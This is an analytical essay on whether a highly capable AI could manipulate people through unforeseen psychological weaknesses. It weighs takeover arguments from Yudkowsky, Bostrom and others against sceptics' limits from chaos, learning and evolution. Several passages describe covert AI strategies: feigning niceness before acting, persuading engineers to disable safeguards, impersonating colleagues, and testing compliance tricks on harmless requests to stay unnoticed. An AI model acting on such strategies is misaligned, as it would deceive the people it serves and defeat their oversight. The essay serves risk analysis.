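# Whether a highly capable AI could manipulate people in ways no one foresaw

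## What is claimed, and the terms of the dispute

Concern about advanced artificial intelligence often centres on what a system might do with computers, laboratories or weapons, but it could also act through people. An AI that had a goal but lacked the physical means to reach it might get people to give it access or money, ignore a warning, or support one side in a conflict. Writers on AI risk have long argued that an AI much more capable than people would be very good at this, and would do it in ways nobody had prepared for.

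In its strongest form, the claim is that human psychology has weaknesses no one has yet discovered, and that a sufficiently capable AI would find them. It would use them on the people it can reach, perhaps through conversation alone, and succeed before anyone understood what was happening. Its targets would have no defence because they would never have thought of the method, and by the time they did, the AI might be beyond their control. The claim is only about ability and takes as given that the AI has a goal at odds with human interests. Why it would have such a goal is a separate question.

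Put this way, it is a chain of four links:

1. People have weak points beyond those already known.
2. A capable AI could find them.
3. It could use them with the access it has, before anyone noticed and responded.
4. The effect would be large enough to matter for a catastrophe.

A weak point is a regularity in human perception, judgement or emotion that someone can use to steer a person against their interest. Psychologists already know many of them. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* sets out Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, which include social proof (people do what they see others doing), obedience to authority, the pull of scarce goods and the wish to stay consistent with an earlier commitment. A competent swindler needs little else, and an AI that used only these principles, patiently and on millions of people at once, could do a great deal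 of harm, but people could foresee that harm.

A strategy is unforeseen if the people it affects had not thought of it and so had not guarded against it. It might exploit an undiscovered psychological weakness, or it might combine known weaknesses in an order or on a scale that nobody expected. Evidence that psychologists have already found most of these weaknesses would therefore count against the claim but not refute it.

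The easiest part of the claim to accept is that an AI would have access to people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with over 100 expert contributors, says at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It adds that AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, could order presents for a target or blackmail them. It is harder to accept that an AI could manipulate people unnoticed, because one that has to find their weak points by trial and error will leave a trail of failed attempts that could expose it.

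How large an effect must be to matter depends on the route to catastrophe. An AI that shifts average opinion by a few percentage points could decide a close election but still fail to persuade a particular engineer to switch off a safeguard. An AI that could persuade that engineer over months of conversation might have no measurable effect on public opinion. A claim of "superhuman persuasion", meaning influence clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders, therefore needs to specify the task and the setting.

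The conclusion requires every link in the chain to hold, which also limits how confident anyone should be in it. A person who gave each link a probability of 70 per cent, assuming the earlier ones held, would arrive at about 24 per cent for the whole, which is still far too high to ignore if the outcome is a catastrophe.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Rational persuasion uses honest, rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Manipulation is influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". They call the distinction contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to tell it from legitimate influence.

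Part of the difficulty is that machines can have some features of human manipulators without the others that usually accompany them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Roughly, a system has an incentive when changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase its reward, the score it is trained to raise. It can have such an incentive without anything we would comfortably call an intention. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who train a model on users' approval may reward it for manipulating those users without meaning to.

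Influence can also be covert without being harmful. In an experiment listed by Bengio and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media with a biased AI writing assistant. Their own beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 per cent of them detected the bias. The influence was largely covert, yet a participant could have agreed with every suggestion on its merits. In another case, researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory. It changed minds as intended, and most observers would call the result an improvement. Conversely, companion chatbots that companies have tuned to hold users' attention can foster psychological dependence that nobody set out to create.

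Very little AI behavior would count as manipulation if the definition required all four features, but most advertising would count if any one were enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who monitors a model for manipulative output must first define manipulation, and that rules strict enough to limit the harm would probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

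Honest persuasion and manipulation could both lead to catastrophe, since a safeguard that an engineer disables is off whatever the reasons were. The distinction still matters because the engineer can show honest reasons to a colleague, who may spot a flaw. An AI whose goal people would reject if they understood it cannot rely on honest reasons throughout, and at some point has to hide something or work around the person's judgement. The claim is therefore mainly about manipulation. However, much of the experimental evidence measures changes in what people say they believe, and these changes alone do not show whether people were manipulated or honestly persuaded.

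### Hard and gradual takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes days to months, which is too fast for society to adapt. A gradual takeoff takes years, and people use many systems of intermediate ability along the way.

Definitions of takeoff speed vary a good deal. The LessWrong entry *AI takeoff* defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three categories, which are fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries, long enough for governments to react and for developers to test each step). A five-year takeoff is therefore soft under the first scheme but moderate under Bostrom's. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* treats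 "continuous", "slow", "soft" and "gradual" as names for a family of views whose holders reject a sudden jump but disagree about the rest.

The number of months is a proxy for whether people get to see weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the strong version arrives. This became clear in the debate that shaped the dispute.

### Where the claim comes from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". The posts appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). According to Hanson, Yudkowsky believed that a single AI could go "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson estimated this as a gain of more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in capability, and thought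 it wildly out of line with the history of economic growth and innovation.

Yudkowsky did not accept the summary. He expected an AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterward. He wrote that his argument would still hold if this rise took two years. The dispute then became as much about concealment as about speed. Hanson replied that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

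In Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff", the AI gains strength by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting more computing power, and then by improving its own design. Manipulation doesn't drive this takeoff, so someone could accept the account and still think that people are hard to manipulate.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave manipulation a definite place in the argument. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book's sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. It would not need social skills from the start, since it might build them if it had strong skills in AI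 research. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares covertly before it acts openly, pretending to be nice and, if need be, escaping from control. One would expect manipulation to matter most during this preparation, while the AI still depends on people's cooperation.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that could out-argue any individual would still fall short if colleagues, newspapers, courts and rival AIs could together undo its work. Many routes to catastrophe seem to require less, so evidence that an AI lacked the superpower would not show that it was harmless. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, later named the more general idea behind the claim, that an agent may have options which people cannot list or search in their own minds.

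### Why doubts about speed and about manipulation are separate

People who doubt a hard takeoff often doubt the manipulation claim too, for decent reasons. Someone who distrusts stories about sudden, unprecedented jumps in ability will distrust both. And if AI improves gradually, the first manipulative systems should be clumsy enough for people to catch and learn from.

Still, neither doubt implies the other. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, gives the central thesis that catastrophe is a plausible result of a rapid explosion of intelligence. It lists as a separate premise that the AI would have the means to bring resources, including humans, under its control. One can therefore accept the explosion but deny this premise, or reject the explosion and still think that AI will become dangerously manipulative at an ordinary pace.

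The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, raises a concern that does not depend on a hard takeoff. It presents persuasion as a profitable application that developers could easily train for, and considers whether dangerous persuasion might arrive before AI systems that scheme against their makers. Its concern does not rest on a low opinion of human judgement, since it calls the effects of persuasion on existing social media probably overblown and grants that evolution should have left no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate a person. Bengio and colleagues also treat manipulation as a present and growing risk while leaving open whether AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate.

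Prominent defenders of the opposite combination, who expect a hard takeoff but doubt manipulation, are harder to name, though there are arguments that could support their position. *The Power of Intelligence*, part of a longer essay, argues that in some domains, including predicting the behaviour of the human brain, performance has a ceiling that no amount of further intelligence would raise. If so, the ceiling applies whether an AI takes a week or thirty years to arrive. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* accepts that even a superintelligence would have limits, but also holds that there is ample room for ability above the human level. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse; Davis asks whether an elephant and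 a mouse might be the better comparison. His objection does not depend on how quickly the AI became intelligent.

Takeoff speed directly affects one link in the argument, the AI's chance to act before anyone notices and responds. A gradual takeoff makes that chance smaller, but it doesn't settle whether undiscovered weak points exist or how much an AI could achieve with them. Doubts about how far people can be steered concern those two questions, however fast the takeoff is.

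The evidence comes from the record of human persuaders, experiments on AI persuasion and on flaws in human judgement, the effects of deployed chatbots on their users, and earlier AI abilities that surprised informed people. None of it tests the claim directly, because no one has yet observed a system far above human ability trying to manipulate people.

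## The argument that a more capable mind would find manipulations no one has imagined

Yudkowsky set this argument out most fully around 2015, in a group of linked entries for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum carry some of the same material. The entries concern advanced AI in general, and manipulation is only one application. Applied to people, the reasoning goes like this:

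1. In any field too complicated for perfect play, a less capable agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more capable one.
2. If the field is also rich, with too many options to search and no easy way to bound what is possible, the less capable agent cannot list what the other might do.
3. Human psychology is a rich field.
4. People do not know all the rules of their own psychology, so some effective manipulations would look useless to them even if someone described them in advance.
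5. An AI much better than people at influencing them would therefore use methods they had not imagined, and would usually get what it wanted.

The conclusion combines a claim about method with a claim about success, and the reasoning supports the first much better than the second.

The argument starts from Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of trying to write about greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

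*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes this argument as a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance.

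Rough predictions are often enough for a defence. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer protects the money even from a swindler whose story nobody at the bank has thought of, as long as the swindler cannot persuade both signatories. Vinge's principle is therefore a bigger problem for defences that depend on recognising the method than for those that limit what any one deceived person can do.

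A reader of the Arbital entry also objected that someone with pencil and paper could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations, given an absurd amount of time. Developers who have a copy of an AI can similarly run it in a test and watch what it does. But to see how it manipulates people, they would have to test it on people or convincing imitations of them.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

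Chess also shows that unpredictable moves need not leave the result in doubt. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Nothing in the formula refers to the moves. A spectator who barely knows the rules could use it, provided that someone had already worked out d from earlier games.

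Arbital separates this kind of uncertainty from plain ignorance by inventing an opponent, RandomBlue. In each position, RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably means you are in more trouble than you thought. By the same reasoning, someone dealing with an AI known to be a very skilled persuader should not dismiss an odd remark as a mistake.

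Yudkowsky restated the case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think most of the future of AI is hard to imagine, but that it is easy to predict that people would, by default, lose control of a superhuman AI. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, supports this kind of forecast with the chess program Stockfish 17. Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict its moves in a game against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They add that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but its success in reaching its goal becomes easier to predict.

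This argument depends heavily on what "smarter" covers. The book's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, requires a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of steering. That presumably includes steering people, so an AI that met the definition would almost certainly be a superb manipulator. But the definition doesn't establish how far an AI could surpass human manipulators. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1* lists whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence among the questions the book takes up. Whether there is a ceiling on persuasion is a separate question, since an AI might far surpass people in physics and mathematics but be only slightly more persuasive than a good salesman.

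Another weakness of the comparison with Stockfish is that chess programs' ratings come from the many games they have played, and no such record exists for an AI far more persuasive than humans. Without that record, no one can estimate d.

A large advantage over other persuaders would not guarantee success either. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's resistance worked like an opponent's rating, with every 400-point advantage multiplying the odds of success by ten, and that the best human persuader could get 1 engineer in 100 to disable a safeguard. An AI rated 400 points above that persuader would succeed with about 9 engineers in 100, and one rated 800 points above with about half. The first AI would be clearly superhuman at the task, but on average it would fail with about ten people before its first success, and any of them could report it.

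### Rich domains and ceilings

Cognitive uncontainability, the idea that an agent may have options people cannot list or search, is always relative to a domain. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice playing against a strong chess program, who cannot imagine every move it might make but knows it will not knock over the board. He also notes that an AI can surprise people while being less competent than they are overall, if it searches a part of the domain that they handle badly. A surprising manipulation by a present-day chatbot would therefore be weak evidence that it was a better persuader than people.

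The Alignment Forum's *rich domain* defines a domain as rich if its search space is too large and irregular for people to find all of the best strategies, and if people cannot easily use its known mechanics to set absolute limits on what someone could achieve. Chess on its own meets only the first condition. LessWrong's *logical game* describes a universe that contains only the board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. It says this game is not rich, even though opponents could not predict Deep Blue's moves. In real-world chess, a player might also bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while the opponent is looking away.

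The Alignment Forum has a longer list of such options, and most of them involve influencing a person, such as fooling the opponent, annoying him, causing a memory error, or bribing the referees. The argument that real-world chess is rich therefore already assumes that people can be influenced in many ways, so it cannot also be evidence for that claim.

Tic-tac-toe is the standard example of a limit on how much intelligence can help. Two competent players always draw, so each player's expected score (E) stays at 0.5 however intelligent one of them becomes. Yudkowsky applies this limit only to the game in isolation, because a program that could get onto the internet might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player in the face.

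Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes another way that more intelligence can stop helping. If height represents success, the problem is a perfectly flat plain with one very high peak in the middle. A searcher on the plain gets no hint of where the peak is, so a better searcher may do no better than a poor one. Arbital does not count such a problem as rich. Persuasion could be partly like this. Some sequence of words might make a particular engineer disable a safeguard, but if every near miss has the same effect as silence, an AI would have no way to work towards it.

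*Advanced agent properties* says in a single sentence that human psychology is rich. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* supports this claim by arguing that psychology seems very complicated, that it has many unknown pathways, and that the exploits people have already discovered often seemed surprising.

Persuasion offers too many options to search exhaustively. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^300 strings of 100 words, and a persuader also chooses whom to approach, when and in what guise. Most of those strings are nonsense, and a huge number of options does not mean that any of them works much better than those people already use.

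No one can easily say what the limits of persuasion are. LessWrong uses chemistry as an example of a field understood well enough to set limits, since chemists know that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Psychologists have no comparable law about what a message could make someone do. But not knowing where the limit is is poor evidence that it is far away.

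Whether persuasion is more like tic-tac-toe or real-world chess seems to depend on the setting. An engineer who never disables a safeguard on an AI's word, and who loses nothing by refusing, is in nearly the same position as a tic-tac-toe player who can always force a draw. A minister who relies on an AI's analysis to decide whether to evacuate a city has no similarly safe rule, because ignoring a true warning could do as much harm as believing a false one. Even the engineer's rule covers only messages he knows come from the AI, so the AI might get around it by persuading his manager or posing as a colleague.

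Successful manipulation therefore depends heavily on the AI's access. A contributor to the discussion in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI may be able to manipulate a person's allies and constituents as well as the person, and to shape nearly all the information that person sees. LessWrong leaves open whether developers could restrict an AI's channels so tightly that the richness of human psychology no longer mattered, and whether the highest reasonable confidence in such confinement is nearer 20 or 80 per cent.

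The Alignment Forum estimates at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence would be cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a device that reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of mathematics. That probability makes relying on containment reckless, but the estimate is much weaker than a claim that containment would fail.

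### Manipulations that people would not recognise

The strong form of the argument relies on unknown rules as well as a long list of options. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces but not a sketch of an air conditioner. LessWrong's version is set in the 10th century and lists some of the facts they would lack, such as the relation between pressure and temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

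If persuasion has something similar, it would undermine human review of an AI's messages. Reviewers could read every message before the AI sent it and approve them all, because none of them knew the fact about human minds that made the messages work. They might still catch a manipulation that was ingenious but relied only on known facts. People could also notice an effect without knowing its cause, as an 11th-century household would notice that the room had become cold. An engineer's colleagues, for example, might notice that he had changed his mind about a safeguard.

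LessWrong argues from history that such facts are likely to exist. People in the 20th century could do things that people in the 10th, though of the same species, could not have recognised as solutions, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe. This is hard to dispute as a point about knowledge in general.

Persuasion, however, seems to have changed much less over those thousand years than cooling has. Students of public speaking still read Aristotle's *Rhetoric* for practical advice, and a medieval swindler would probably recognise many of today's frauds, though not the technology they use. This may mean that few hidden laws are left to find, or that nobody has yet studied persuasion with good enough instruments, much as nobody could study heat properly before the thermometer.

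Engineers could build air conditioners because earlier generations had spent centuries experimenting with gases, heat and electricity. An AI that had to discover unknown laws of psychology might likewise need a long series of experiments on people.

### What the study of expertise adds

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits and draws on research about how people become experts to ask whether humans are anywhere near them. In the research he reviews, experts learn to notice the few cues that matter and to mentally simulate what might happen next. These simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, perhaps because human working memory can hold no more. An AI with a larger working memory might track many more factors and steps.

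Expertise develops only where cues have a stable relation to outcomes and feedback is quick and clear. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of occupations whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters do well. Clinical psychologists, counsellors, personnel selectors, parole officers and judges of lie-detector tests do badly, and nearly all of them have to judge other people.

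A sceptic could take this as a sign that people are inherently hard to read, but it could also mean that these experts rarely find out whether they were right, in which case an AI with better records might do far better. Sotala leans towards the second explanation. He points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and suggests that individuals' behaviour could become more predictable in the same way. By 2015, programs could use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. But changing what someone does takes more than knowing their personality.

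An AI might also learn social skills without revealing itself. AlphaGo learned Go by studying human games and playing against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, though not conversation. Sotala argues that an AI could instead test its predictions on the internet's enormous record of real conversations, in forums, mailing lists and videos, without talking to anyone.

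This is a good reason to expect an AI to learn the methods people already use, including some they have never put into words. It is a weaker reason to expect entirely new methods, because the record mainly shows how people respond to things others have thought to say. The AI would have to infer or test how people respond to anything else.

Sotala also sees no reason why the gains from intelligence should run out at the human level, which is constrained by the width of the birth canal, the energy that brain tissue consumes and the speed of signals in neurons. In a long-running study of young people in the most able 1 per cent, 32 per cent of the top quarter of this group earned doctorates, compared with 20 per cent of the bottom quarter. The top quarter also held more patents. Greater ability therefore still brings gains near the top of the human range, though doctorates and patents measure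 academic and technical success and are weak evidence about influence over others.

Sotala expects that an AI could adapt to new situations faster than its human adversaries, as a strong player does without having worked out the game from the first move. He calls a master plan covering every contingency surely impossible. Vinge's principle is only that a superior agent's moves would be hard to predict. Sotala's argument also gives some reason to think that an AI could become the superior agent.

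### Whether the best manipulators so far mark the limit

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that a more capable AI could manipulate people much better than the most successful human manipulators. He could imagine an AI that equalled L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but was sceptical that any AI could become a "super-Hubbard" who turned everyone into devotees, including people who would normally never join a cult.

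The writer Scott Alexander replied that anyone who thinks something stops at the most extreme level yet observed should bear a heavy burden of proof. He suggested that Socrates might have thought nothing could get colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit (4 degrees Celsius), because Athens probably never did. Absolute zero is about 277 Celsius degrees lower, and scientists established that limit through careful experiments and theory. Alexander allowed that the best manipulator so far might also be the best possible one, but he had seen no evidence for it. He also denied that Hubbard held the record, since the founders of some political and religious movements had won far greater followings.

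Alexander's argument works well against anyone who is confident that Hubbard marks the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is far away. Some records are close to what is possible, as in sprinting, where new champions improve on old ones by hundredths of a second. How much room is left depends on how thoroughly people have already explored the possibilities.

A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspects that humans have explored persuasion very thoroughly. Persuading others has affected reproductive success for a long time, so evolution should have made the human mind good at it, which it did not do for mathematics. The commenter therefore expects superhuman mathematics to arrive long before superhuman persuasion, but is unsure because existing language models are already fairly persuasive.

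Evolution, however, could only improve human persuaders, who had one brain each and mostly spoke face to face to people they knew. None of them could hold a million conversations at once, remember every word and compare the results. Humans may be close to the best that such a creature can do, and an AI could still be much more persuasive. At least in written conversation, AI already seems able to surpass the best humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded experts, who matched the AI only when the researchers constrained it.

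Nostalgebraist's doubt is hardest to answer when the target is strongly disposed to resist. A persuader can win millions of followers by finding the people most open to the message. An AI that could talk to everyone would be very good at finding those people, but that would not help it persuade everyone else.

### Whether evidence could count against the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions of catastrophe can't be falsified. They write for Mechanize and say critics tell them the company's work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the related complaint that the pair are "persistently unable to update their priors".

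The charge that this argument cannot be tested has some force. If an AI fails to manipulate people, a believer can say that it was not yet capable enough, and no list of people's known weak points can rule out unknown ones. No one can give a sceptic an example of a manipulation that no one has imagined, because describing one requires imagining it.

Yudkowsky's earlier entries suggest a reply. *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. It makes predictions about results, which people can measure in weaker systems. If it is possible to be much more persuasive than the best humans, more capable models should influence people more than less capable ones do, given the same access and time. If the strong form is also right, psychologists should sometimes find that an AI has succeeded for reasons they did not know about and can explain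 only afterwards.

Several generations of more capable models that influenced people no more than their predecessors would therefore count against the argument. A believer could still say that the next model would break through, but less plausibly each time. Suppose someone sees a one-in-three chance that AI could become far better at influencing people than the best humans, and thinks a generation without progress is half as likely if this is true as if it is false. One generation without progress should lower that estimate to one in five, and a second to one in nine. Someone who saw both and stayed at one in three would be open to Barnett and colleagues' charge.

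## The sceptics' first argument: limits on how far people can be predicted and moved

An AI that understood people far better than anyone now alive might still be limited by human nature, or by how anyone has to learn about people. Sceptics have argued that human behaviour is too chaotic to predict for long, that an AI could not get enough practice, that evolution has already taken persuasion about as far as it can go, and that intelligence gives less power over others than it does in stories of AI takeover. These arguments do not depend on one another.

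### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts base their case on chaos theory in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If someone measures the starting state with an error of ε, the error in the forecast after a time t is roughly

ε × e^(λt),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at

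T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε).

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast horizon only slightly. Measuring the starting state a million times more accurately adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day and the gain is about 20 days. Another millionfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

Weather is the standard example of a limit on prediction. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts for the next few days have steadily improved, but that after about ten days simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Even a superintelligence could not remove the error altogether, because quantum physics limits the precision of any measurement.

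Single neurons and small networks of neurons are also sometimes chaotic. If the whole brain amplifies tiny differences in the same way, even a superintelligence could not foresee how a person would respond in some circumstances, and would find it harder to gain what Heninger and Johnson call "precise, long-term control". They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. But they leave open whether the brain is mostly chaotic, or whether steadier processes at some intermediate scale stop the errors from growing. Nobody has a value of λ, the rate at which such errors grow, for decisions such as whether an engineer will disable a safeguard.

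Some behaviour is not chaotic. A man who has voted for the same party for forty years will probably do so again, but this predictable voter is hard to move. Someone who changes her mind at the slightest nudge is hard to steer towards a particular view. A manipulator needs a response that is both strong and reliable. Chaos would make such responses rarer but would not rule them out.

Whether the AI must manipulate a particular person also matters. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. An AI that needed a password from any one of 10,000 employees could work from averages, but an AI that needed one from a particular engineer could not.

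The main reply is that manipulators do not have to forecast far ahead, because they can steer. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* compares this to pinball, where an expert does not work out the ball's whole path but keeps it in the parts of the table where he can control it. Suppose a persuader talks to someone at intervals of τ and each time corrects any drift, bringing the error back down to ε. The error then has to stay within tolerance only until the next conversation:

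ε × e^(λτ) < Δ.

The accuracy the persuader needs does not depend on the total length of the campaign. If errors double every day and the persuader talks to the engineer daily, an error just under half the tolerance is small enough. This assumes that the persuader can push hard enough to undo the drift, which a sceptic might well deny.

Another commenter went further and called chaotic systems "steerable", since a tiny push in the right place eventually has a large effect. Others answered that this takes continual contact, and that people with quicker feedback can push back. The engineer's colleagues and family also talk to him every day. One commenter suggested that if chaos meant a weakly superintelligent AI had to keep renewing its influence on a person, a nature retreat might clear the person's mind of it, but called that a big "if".

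Chaos therefore matters most when an AI's plan depends on one message producing an exact response weeks later, or on each person in a long chain reacting as expected. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, extend the point to strategy in general. They expect a skilled forecaster's advantage over a simple rule of thumb to shrink as the horizon lengthens, until the two do equally well. They therefore doubt that an AI would gain much from plans too intricate for people to follow. A reader objected that an AI has to find only one such plan that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. That is true, but the AI would also have to know in advance which plan would work.

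### Learning without enough practice

Learning something new about how people respond usually requires experimenting on people. An AI could practise on a simulated person instead, but a simulation built from existing records would poorly predict how people respond to anything unlike what those records contain.

Barak and Edelman explain why learning is especially hard when the reward comes late. Suppose that an AI is rewarded only if it completes a plan of H steps, and that each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the end is

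(1 - q)^H.

If each step has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the AI completes a ten-step plan about 35 per cent of the time, but a fifty-step plan only about once in 200 attempts. Almost every long attempt fails, and the AI can learn little from the failures about which steps were good.

The sceptics add that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, but an AI acting in the real world cannot. An engineer who has refused a clumsy request to disable a safeguard will remember it the next day, and may already have told the security team.

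An AI would also need a lot of trials to find a small improvement. Suppose a known trick gets 1 person in 100 to comply, and a new one gets 2 in 100. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), the AI would have to try each trick on about 2,300 people, or 4,600 in total, to tell them apart. It couldn't make that many requests to disable a safeguard without someone objecting, though it could test the tricks on harmless requests.

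However, AI systems already talk to far more people than any human persuader could. Among 700 million weekly users, 4,600 people would be about one in 150,000. An AI could use harmless requests, such as suggestions to try a recipe, to find out which wording makes people more compliant, and nobody would see an attack. But it would then have to assume that the result carried over to requests that people guard against, and that assumption becomes less safe as the stakes rise.

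These conversations are also less useful to an AI than one might expect from their number, because a deployed chatbot usually doesn't learn from them as they happen. Instead, its developers collect data and use some of it to train later versions. Barak and Edelman expect training to determine many of a system's fundamental abilities. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words) a year and that future AIs will train on about a trillion, as much as the worker would take in over 500,000 years. If they are right, an AI is less likely to discover a new weak point on its own initiative than to acquire the ability to exploit one in training, where developers choose what to reward.

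Developers might still reward manipulation without noticing. *What failure looks like* describes a future in which human reasoning gradually loses out to manipulation and deception that is "continuously improving by trial and error". An AI in that future would not need to experiment in secret, because ordinary commercial testing would supply the feedback. This is a good answer to the objection about practice, but a slow process that people could observe is very different from an AI succeeding before anyone understands what is happening.

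The metrics companies choose would also shape what their systems learn. Ratings, return visits and purchases reward a model for pleasing people and keeping their attention. They don't directly reward it for getting an engineer to disable a safeguard, although the ability to win people's trust would help with almost any manipulation.

### What evolution may have left

Sceptics suggest that evolution has already brought human persuaders close to the limit, but the argument is stronger if it is about how well listeners resist persuasion. People who let any stranger talk them out of their food, or into fighting for him, would have left fewer descendants. Whenever persuaders found a better technique, evolution would have favoured listeners who could resist it. If a few words could reliably override anyone's judgement, somebody would probably have found them long ago. The cognitive scientist Hugo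 Mercier has similarly argued that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought.

Scott Alexander has attacked evolutionary arguments of this kind in a dispute about forecasting. His reply is quoted in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He says that life on the African savannah put no particular pressure on people to achieve the best possible forecasting score, so there is little reason to think that they did. This argument is weaker for persuasion, which was surely useful on the savannah. He also says there is some evidence that humans evolved higher intelligence after agriculture began, and this point applies better to persuasion. If so, they had not reached the limit before then, and it would be odd if the last short round of selection had taken them exactly to it.

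Evolution would not have maximised resistance either, because resistance has a cost. Someone who believed nobody would learn nothing from other people. Suppose that following good advice gains you 1 unit, that following bad advice loses you c, and that an adviser's advice is good with probability p. Trusting the adviser pays on average if

p > c/(1 + c).

If the harm from bad advice is 10 times the benefit of good advice, an adviser is worth trusting only if the advice is good more than 91 per cent of the time. Someone who misleads you one time in twenty meets that standard. But an AI could give hundreds of honest answers and save its deception for a decision where the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit. People should then demand 99.9 per cent reliability, much as they ask for a second opinion before surgery, but this defence works only if they realise how much is at stake.

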